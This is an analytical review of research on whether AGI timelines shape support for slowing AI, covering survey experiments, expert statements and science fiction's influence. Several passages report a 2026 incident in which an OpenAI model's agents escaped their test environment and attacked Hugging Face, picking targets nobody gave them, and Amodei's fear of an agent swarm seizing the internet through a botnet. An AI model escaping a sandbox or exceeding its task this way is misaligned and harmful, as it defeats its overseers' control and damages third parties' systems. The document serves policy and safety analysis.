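The failure of the theory doesn't fully explain Menon and Zhang's result, because the date also affects whether people's own wages are at risk. A 60-year-old who read in 2024 that AI would take jobs in 2060 would be 96 by then and had no reason to fear for their own wages, but one who read "2026" did. If people answered from self-interest, the earlier date should have worried at least the older workers more.

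Perhaps they were thinking about the country or their children rather than themselves. A larger experiment on automation gives some support for this. In it, political statements changed people's views on policy but not how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs.

### What a politician's warning can change

For that larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology.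 In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. They could also choose one of three petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or decline to sign any. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

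| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No reliable change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Battiston and colleagues varied whether the future would be good or bad, while Menon and Zhang varied when a bad future would come, so their results don't necessarily conflict, though they appear to. The politician also promised a policy, so some readers may have responded to the promise and ignored the economics.

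A government can "intervene" by subsidising AI as well as by restricting it. When respondents picked specific policies, all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. An optimistic speech is unlikely to frighten people into wanting regulation, so perhaps people choose more policies whenever they have just read about a subject.

The experiments' results on specific policies are more alike than they first appear. The pessimistic statement made many more people mention job losses, but support for policies to protect workers was not notably higher than after the optimistic statement, except for a tax on robots. Menon and Zhang also found more concern but no change in policy preferences.

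About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but about 3% signed one on the website. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention but didn't make people more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties avoid the subject partly because talking about it doesn't mobilise voters.

### Why an early date changed so little

Menon and Zhang's respondents may not have believed the early dates. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than 2026, which would explain why only the distant date reliably raised worry, but they did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

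It is also hard to reconcile with the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, because people who already expected AGI by 2025 should not have found 2026 hard to believe. But someone who took "AGI" to mean a chatbot could expect it that soon and still think it absurd that nurses would be out of work by then.

If disbelief is the problem, evidence should persuade people better than predictions do. The research firm Engagious found signs of this in summer 2026, when it tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

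In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified and now found catastrophic risks plausible.

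Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it cannot be sure that the incident made the difference. It was also looking for messages that would win support for safety rules. Still, people can accept a real event without trusting a forecaster, whereas Menon and Zhang's respondents had only experts' predictions to rely on.

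The focus groups also found that participants in the first round already supported all six safety measures Engagious proposed, including government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that belief in the danger drives support for policy. The August script made the danger more believable to people who already wanted the rules.

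That suggests another explanation, which is that support for action is already too high for an early date to raise it much. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries they surveyed, and most Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute wanted an immediate pause. But high support can shrink an effect without removing it. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, support started at 64% and the pessimistic statement raised it by nearly seven points.

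Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, however, people moved most when a three-paragraph statement from an imaginary politician contradicted what they already thought. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, while the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Their views were not fixed, and may have been held loosely enough to change and then change back. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups, though Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may have hidden any lasting effect.

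The texts in Menon and Zhang's experiment may also have been too weak, since a respondent in a hurry can miss a year mentioned in a paragraph. Battiston and colleagues made people answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and about 41% made at least one mistake. They also had more than four times as many people in each group. With groups of 610, they would have failed to detect the balanced statement's four-point effect about seven times in ten.

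The best-supported of these explanations are that people didn't believe the text or that it was too weak, because they hardly changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear. If their estimates didn't change, the lack of change in their policy views needs no separate explanation.

### Job policies are not a slowdown

Even a perfect test of Menon and Zhang's question would not show whether people with short timelines want AI development slowed. A basic income and retraining help workers after machines have replaced them. Limits on automation are closer to a slowdown, but a government could ban a bank from replacing its clerks and still let laboratories build AGI.

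The reasons for acting early also differ. Workers can still retrain after AI arrives, though starting earlier is better, but safety testing has to happen before a dangerous system escapes. Telling people that AI will come soon might therefore increase support for safety rules more than it did for retraining.

Menon and Zhang also ran their experiment more than two years before the incidents and warnings of summer 2026. A forecast that seemed far-fetched to an American in March 2024 might not seem so now. It is equally possible that Americans who had heard a great deal about AI by that summer would be unaffected by one more predicted date, and the experiment can't show which is true.

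### Whether warnings about extinction crowd out present harms

Critics of talk about future AI argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If they are right, campaigners who announce that AGI is near could do damage even if they don't change anyone's mind about a pause.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, run between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms and a third read five about its benefits. The headlines came with short introductions, and ChatGPT had rewritten both in the style of the *New York Times*. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable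 AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the February experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points.

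The strongest evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms came in May, when those who read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In June they repeated the question with a larger sample and found no reliable effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would summarize these results more accurately than the flat denial in their title.

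Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, as about equally serious. Anyone who took human extinction literally would surely rate it as more serious than misinformation, so some people may have used the impact scale to express general unease.

Rating scales are also a weak test of whether one danger distracts people from another, because a person can rate both highly, while a parliament with little time for AI has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals. But it leaves open what happens to research money, expertise and regulators' attention, which is where critics think the harm occurs. Researchers would have to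 track budgets and parliamentary agendas to settle that, since experiments that show headlines to volunteers can't.

The experiments help explain the link between timelines and policy mainly by showing that a few headlines can change how dangerous people think AI is. Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for slowing AI in the 2023 survey data. If perceived risk also causes that support, messages about danger should raise it more than messages about dates. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance in their May experiment, though their article concentrates on the risk ratings. They have published their data, so other researchers could check whether the alarming headlines raised support for governance.

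### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have given people different dates for AGI and then measured whether they want AI regulated or paused. Some newer studies come close. The trial registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which was due to run in June 2026, includes an index of support for AI regulation. Its researchers planned to show people one of three videos and vary what they learned about capital. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk of automation to their own jobs, rather than their beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

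The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. All participants would read the same definition of AGI and the same short account of its possible benefits and harms. Half would read that forecasters expect AGI around 2030, and the other half that they expect it around 2050. Both texts could be honest, since Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast is close to 2030 and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is close to 2050.

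Within each half, some people would read that change will probably be gradual and others that it will probably be sudden. Otherwise, a reader who saw "2030" might also assume the change would be sudden, and the researchers could not tell which belief had changed the answer.

Respondents would then give their own date for AGI, so that researchers could see whether the text had changed it. The policy questions would cover mandatory safety tests and a pause. They would include a reason to continue as well as a reason to stop, so that support would have room to rise.

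An experiment with about 8,700 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference between those told the earlier date and those told the later one, which would be politically interesting. That sample would be more than three times the size of Menon and Zhang's, but smaller than Battiston and colleagues'. The same participants could be used to compare gradual and sudden change.

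If reading that AI would come soon made people expect it years earlier but didn't change their support for a pause, the Sentience Institute would have to give up its expectation that short timelines increase support for AI laws. If support also rose, the researchers would need to survey the same people again a few months later, because a change in opinion that fades by then is unlikely to affect how anyone votes.

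## Experts with short and long timelines on slowing AI down

Many experts have said openly both how fast they expect AI to advance and what they want done about it, which allows a comparison that public polls do not. In 2026, experts who expected rapid progress were divided over whether to slow AI down, and so were those who doubted it. If short timelines made people want a slowdown, most of the first group should support one and most of the second should object.

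### Two calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all the most advanced AI projects together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

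People with very different wishes could therefore sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree, and the comments in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* show how widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban might soon become urgent, while another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping. All four accepted that AI might soon accelerate dangerously, so disagreement about that possibility does not explain why they wanted different things.

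The signatures are a poor guide to what AI workers in general think. Mowshowitz quotes a count of 1,095 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4% of those companies' combined staff on LinkedIn. The share was almost 10% at Anthropic and 2% at Google. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never heard of the statement. According to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

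In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

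His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used the extra time to learn how to prevent such behaviour. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. On this account, a slowdown is worthwhile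 only when researchers can use the time well, however near AGI is.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In 2023 he took the prospect of early AGI seriously and argued that an early arrival might be safer. He still expects rapid progress, so his change of policy is unlikely to come from a change in his timeline. A more likely reason is the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and soon afterwards said that AI might have to be paced so that society had time to prepare.

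Altman's support commits OpenAI to less than it may seem. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could have been. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has slowed down, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

### Powerful AI as a reason to hurry

Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, argued in September that his country should not slow down its AI development. He said a leading country can adjust its speed, but one still catching up is in an entirely different position. He expects the gap between countries that build AI approaching human intelligence and those that cannot to spread to industry and national security, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*. Bae also urged caution about unlimited acceleration, but the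 prospect of AI close to human ability makes him want South Korea to go faster.

Donald Trump rejected any significant slowdown for a similar reason, saying the United States could not give up its lead over China. A lead matters more if the technology is about to become very powerful, so a politician who came to believe that AGI was three years away might well support a race more strongly.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that belief in a transformative AGI creates pressure to build it first. They find the idea in the work of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1993 he wrote that the desire for competitive advantage would help bring about superintelligence, because people with so much to gain would stop at nothing to be first. Forecasts that AGI is near may therefore be partly self-fulfilling,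 because if governments expect it soon and race to build it, it will probably arrive sooner.

Amodei feels this pressure too. He wants democracies to slow down, but not so much that China overtakes them, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He favors both the slowdown and the restrictions because he believes dangerous AI is near.

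Some people with short timelines have also thought it was too early to slow AI down. Mowshowitz takes the risk of human extinction seriously and thought a slowdown might soon become necessary. But he writes that until the attack on Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the available methods were poor and it was too early. He wanted governments to prepare and companies to spend more on safety.

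Financial interests complicate all these positions. The investor Michael Burry called the appeals for a slowdown self-serving because they would protect the leading companies just as competitors were catching up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, said "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The companies asking for a slowdown and the supplier opposing it could all profit from getting their way, so self-interest is no reason to believe one side over the other.

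### Sceptics who want different things

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known opponent of a slowdown among AI researchers. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that large language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He also dismissed AI taking over the world as science fiction and rejected calls to slow AI development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and dominate humanity.

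These claims are about method and takeoff speed, not when AGI will arrive. LeCun founded AMI Labs to build systems that learn to predict the physical world. A person could agree with everything he said in Seoul and still expect AGI from such systems within ten years. His relaxed view of AI seems to come from his confidence that change will be gradual and that engineers can keep control of it.

LeCun and Amodei may also disagree less about present AI than their language suggests. LeCun said that AI merely reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Amodei fears that AI will speed up its own development and that it will attack computer networks, and both depend mainly on skill with software. The two disagree about how much harm a machine can do if it programs very well but understands the physical world badly.

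LeCun and Amodei interpret the Hugging Face attack differently. LeCun has "zero concerns" about it (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents did what people had asked, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI. Amodei thinks the agents chose targets unrelated to their task. Better sandboxes would solve the problem if LeCun is right, but if Amodei is right, they would help only until the agents became good enough to escape from those too.

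LeCun has opposed much of the proposed AI regulation. But in Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Governments inspect and certify jets before they carry passengers, so his comparison is a better argument for regulating AI than against it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but he has called for regulation, including in testimony to the US Senate in 2023. These positions are consistent because software that is far from AGI can still harm people, such as patients in a hospital that relies on software that gives wrong answers in a confident tone.

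The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will raise productivity much but expects serious disruption. He said AI would likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Burry questioned whether the technology now in development counts as AGI, and treated that as another reason to distrust the warnings.

People with different timelines can also support the same ban. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter, which over 50,000 people signed, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gives the text, which contains no date, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 can sign it as consistently as someone who expects it in 2028.

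### "AGI is near, so slow down now"

The argument from a short timeline to a slowdown has four premises:

1. AGI is near.
2. Rules take years to make.
3. Delay would lower the risk.
4. Delay is feasible.

Many experts reject the first premise, that AGI is near. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey estimated that machines would not have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task until 2047. But Amodei's warning doesn't depend on AGI, because a botnet requires only very good hacking. His premise that dangerous AI is near is easier to defend, but it also weakens the case for a general slowdown, since a more limited remedy, such as more secure testing, might be enough for a narrower danger.

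On the second premise, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politicians to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and people working on AI to the hobbits who try to hurry him. Laws do often take years, but this is in tension with the first premise. A law that takes three years from first draft to enforcement will come too late if AGI is two years away, while legislators can wait if AGI is thirty years away. The case for starting now is strongest if AGI is perhaps four to eight years away, or if nobody knows and that range is a real possibility.

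People who expect danger within a year or two therefore have reason to look for something quicker than legislation. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI published a letter urging companies to coordinate on a slower pace themselves, which they called probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Altman also said that companies need not wait for legislation.

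AI developers could also agree in advance to stop work together if tests reveal dangerous abilities, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposes. The paper cites an earlier survey of 51 experts, in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts who expect AGI in 2030 and those who expect it in 2060 can both accept this rule because it depends on test results rather than forecasts, provided that the tests work and companies report the results honestly.

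The third premise is harder to assess. Altman worried in 2023 that delay could build up a stock of computing power and make takeoff more sudden. Delay helps only if careful developers use the time well and less careful ones don't use it to catch up. Amodei acknowledges that delay would also do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a two-year delay would leave many other families in the same position.

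Amodei replies that researchers can now learn so much from existing models that the extra time would be worth the drawbacks of slowing down. That is plausible for a year or two, but he doesn't measure how much safer each year of delay would make AI. His premise also doesn't support a long slowdown, because extra time should become less valuable once researchers have learned what they can from current models.

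Competition is the main objection to the fourth premise. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that races wins the market if its rival slows down, and avoids losing it if its rival races too. So both race, though both would have preferred that both slow down.

This model assumes that the race is worth winning. A company that expected the race to end in catastrophe would rather slow down, if it could be sure that its rival had too. The main problem is then trust, and Amodei's embedded evaluators address it by letting companies check on each other through a third party. The evaluators would not help with a company or country that refused to admit them. Antitrust law may also forbid competitors from agreeing to limit their progress. Amodei wants government help with this, while Altman thinks the companies can begin without an exemption.

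David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, thought the difficulty of slowing AI down was exaggerated. Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, he said, so they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. That would work only while nobody else was close behind. Burry thinks competitors are catching up fast, and if he is right, an agreement between the two companies would not delay superintelligence for long.

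### "AGI is far, so regulation is premature"

The opposite argument also depends on more than when AGI will arrive. Its premises are that AGI is far away, that AI needs little regulation before AGI arrives, that governments will have time to act once AGI is closer, and that acting early does more harm than good.

A late median date does not rule out early arrival. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, but a 10% chance by 2034. People insure their houses against fire, which is much less likely. Whether a 10% chance justifies a rule depends on how burdensome the rule is, and a requirement to report safety tests is far less burdensome than a ban on training new models.

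The second premise is the weakest. AI agents have already broken into a company, and Acemoglu's forecast of job losses doesn't depend on AGI. Many of the rules that officials support have nothing to do with AGI either. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Across both surveys, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules and 55% wanted stricter requirements for the use of AI in judicial decisions, where a judge can rely too heavily on a bad risk score however far away AGI is.

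The third premise depends on takeoff speed. If change is gradual, as LeCun expects, governments will see it coming and can tighten the rules as they go. If change is sudden, governments will have no more time to react to a late arrival than to an early one. A late arrival would give them decades to prepare, but anyone who thought regulation premature would advise them not to use that time.

The last premise is stronger. Legislators who regulate a technology before they understand it may write rules for the wrong thing. A law drafted in 2015 to control programs that play games would not have been much use against chatbots. Amodei made essentially this argument about the 2023 pause, although he expected powerful AI far sooner than most people who call regulation premature. The argument is a good reason to postpone detailed technical requirements, but a much weaker reason to postpone inspections,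 incident reports and other ways for governments to learn what the rules should be.

### What surveys of experts add

Public figures such as LeCun and Amodei show that a person's timeline doesn't determine their policy views. To learn how common each combination of timeline and policy view is, researchers have to ask larger groups about both.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for the AI Impacts project. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority. Their timelines also varied widely, but the overall results don't show whether researchers with shorter timelines were more likely to want slower progress.

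The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before the Hugging Face attack became public. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 93% had worked on AI policy. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. More than half also thought the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI had reached or passed the highest level they would accept.

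Neither answer states a preference about how fast AI should advance. An official who finds the risk too high might want a slowdown, but might equally want better defences or for the United States to reach AGI before a less careful rival. When the institute's launch panel discussed what policymakers should do, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute suggested helping poorly funded organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks, talking to China, and using the government's existing powers. None of these would necessarily slow AI, though his organisation has campaigned for a pause.

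Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials and found that Democrats and Republicans expected AI to have similar effects on most questions but differed more over policy. In 2023, 84% of Democrats wanted AI regulated, compared with 68% of Republicans. The officials forecast AI's effects rather than its arrival date, but because they disagreed about regulation despite similar forecasts, agreement about timelines would probably not produce agreement about policy either.

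The only available correlation comes from AI safety specialists. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would become extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%.

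Those who expected AGI sooner tended to estimate a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Timelines would account for about 6% of the variation in estimated risk. With a sample of 59, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no link.

The survey's choice of respondents could also have hidden a stronger link between timelines and views on slowing AI down. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to make a career of AI safety, and every date in the survey fell between 2027 and 2045. Such a narrow range makes any effect of timelines harder to detect. The few specialists with later dates may also be unusually worried for other reasons, since they chose this work anyway. The result therefore can't be applied to AI researchers in general, let alone to voters.

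Respondents' priorities did vary with their timelines. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or less effort into various risks. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. People with later dates leaned clearly towards less. But the question was about how a small field should divide its time and money, which is separate from what governments should allow. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause added as its own category, and would have given it "much more".

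## Whether science fiction changes opinions about AI

Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, wonders whether people would fear such machines if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him and argues that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers understand. If so, films might help explain why many people want AI slowed, regardless of when they expect AGI. Researchers looking for this influence have mostly found weak effects, which differ between groups of viewers.

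### Reminders of killer robots

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran the most direct test, a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe on the website Good Authority. They asked people which hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the film questions first. If films shape opinion on autonomous weapons, thinking about the films should make people more hostile to the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition.

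Neither the reminder nor the name had a reliable effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them or more supportive of a campaign against them.

In a study Young and Carpenter published in 2018, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Answering the questions about films first strengthened this opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. The researchers therefore answered "yes and no" in the article's title, which asks whether science fiction affects political fact.

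The researchers could randomly choose who answered the film questions first, but not who had spent years watching science fiction. Fans may oppose autonomous weapons for other reasons, such as having read more about technology. The effect of reminding fans of the films by asking those questions first is better evidence, because the fans who got the reminder were chosen at random. But devoted fans were a small part of the sample, so another survey might not find the same effect.

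A reminder is also a weak test of what films do, because an American who has known about the Terminator since childhood learns nothing new from a survey question about it. Mentioning films did not noticeably change most people's opinions that day, but the experiment could not measure what those people would think if the films had never existed.

When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves worried people more than campaigners' language did. That seems likely, although people don't always know where their opinions come from.

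Even if films don't change most voters' opinions, they could still affect policy by influencing the few people who campaign for treaties or negotiate them, which a survey of the public would not show. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons to explore that possibility.

### Whether science fiction fans support AI

In March 2020, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it, according to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020). Young and Carpenter, by contrast, found that science fiction fans were more hostile to autonomous weapons than other people were. These findings are compatible, because a person can want AI to diagnose cancer without wanting it to choose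 military targets.

Science fiction fans may differ from other people in age, education or interest in technology, so the twelve-point gap does not show that films made them more supportive of AI. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed the same survey with controls for these and other differences, and found no reliable link between watching science fiction and supporting AI. When they questioned 1,205 of the 1,936 respondents again that autumn, people who had watched more science fiction in March had not become reliably more or less supportive.

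Two other habits, following technology news and talking about technology, also seemed to matter. Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who regularly followed technology news, they predicted a score of 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among people who never followed the news, the scores were almost equal. Among science fiction fans, the predicted score was lower for those who regularly discussed technology with friends, family or colleagues (1.77) than for those who never did (2.65).

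Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news stories about AI led fans to think of science fiction's helpful machines and to dismiss the menacing ones as exaggerated. Conversations may have had the opposite effect because menacing machines are more fun to talk about than helpful ones. The survey asked only how often people read and talked, so both explanations are guesses about what they read and said.

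The effects are also smaller than these scores suggest. The published coefficients imply that the large gaps apply to people who follow technology news nearly every day but hardly ever talk about it, or the reverse. Among people who do both nearly every day, the effects roughly cancel, and a regular viewer of science fiction would score about 0.2 points lower than someone who never watches it. Adding all the combinations of habits to the analysis explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support.

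If news coverage does affect how people interpret films, the pattern may have changed since 2020. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 news stories from that year and found that 55% presented AI as a source of social progress, while 33% presented it as a danger that could get out of control. In the summer of 2026, fans who followed the news read about AI agents escaping from their tests, which would have made films about menacing AI seem less exaggerated.

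Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Bingaman, Brewer and others, that gives better evidence that images from films can affect opinions. Participants saw text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger, with pictures of friendly robots or of menacing machines such as Skynet. Support for AI was highest among those who saw the hopeful text with friendly robots and lowest among those who saw the alarming text with menacing machines. Pictures from films may therefore strengthen an argument with the same message, even if reminding people of the films has little effect by itself.

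In the March survey, only 11% mentioned science fiction when asked what came to mind about AI, and 35 of the 1,936 respondents named the Terminator or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than others once the researchers controlled for other differences.

### Whether people think the films are realistic

People may learn about AI from films without believing what they see. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a survey of 1,222 US residents in spring 2020. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think AI could replace human jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

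Nader and colleagues found larger differences when they asked whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. The percentages in this table come from their published counts.

| Belief about AI | Among people who thought portrayals realistic | Among people who thought them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
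| I could have an emotional relationship with it (excluding neutral answers) | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about its future (excluding neutral answers) | 83% | 64% |

The difference in belief about a takeover is the weakest result in the table. Nader and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but their test probably also included people with no opinion on whether portrayals were realistic. When only the two groups in the table are compared, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five.

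People who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that believable films frighten people. They may have been thinking of films about helpful robots, such as WALL-E, which give viewers little reason to fear AI. When Nader and colleagues asked which images people associated with AI in entertainment, the most common answers were helpful robots, chosen by 647 respondents, and killer robots, chosen by 527.

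The survey cannot show whether films changed anyone's beliefs. A person who already thinks AI could become a companion will probably find *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, more realistic than a sceptic will.

### Disasters are easier to imagine

The sociologists Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. The students described a very bad future with AI and a very good one, without having to say how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they said what they thought would happen.

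The students found it easy to describe disasters, and often borrowed them from films. Some just named *The Matrix* or *Terminator* and expected the interviewer to understand. Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer, with better hospitals and robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think it could make the public less able to debate what it wants from AI, since people will find it hard to work towards a future they can't picture.

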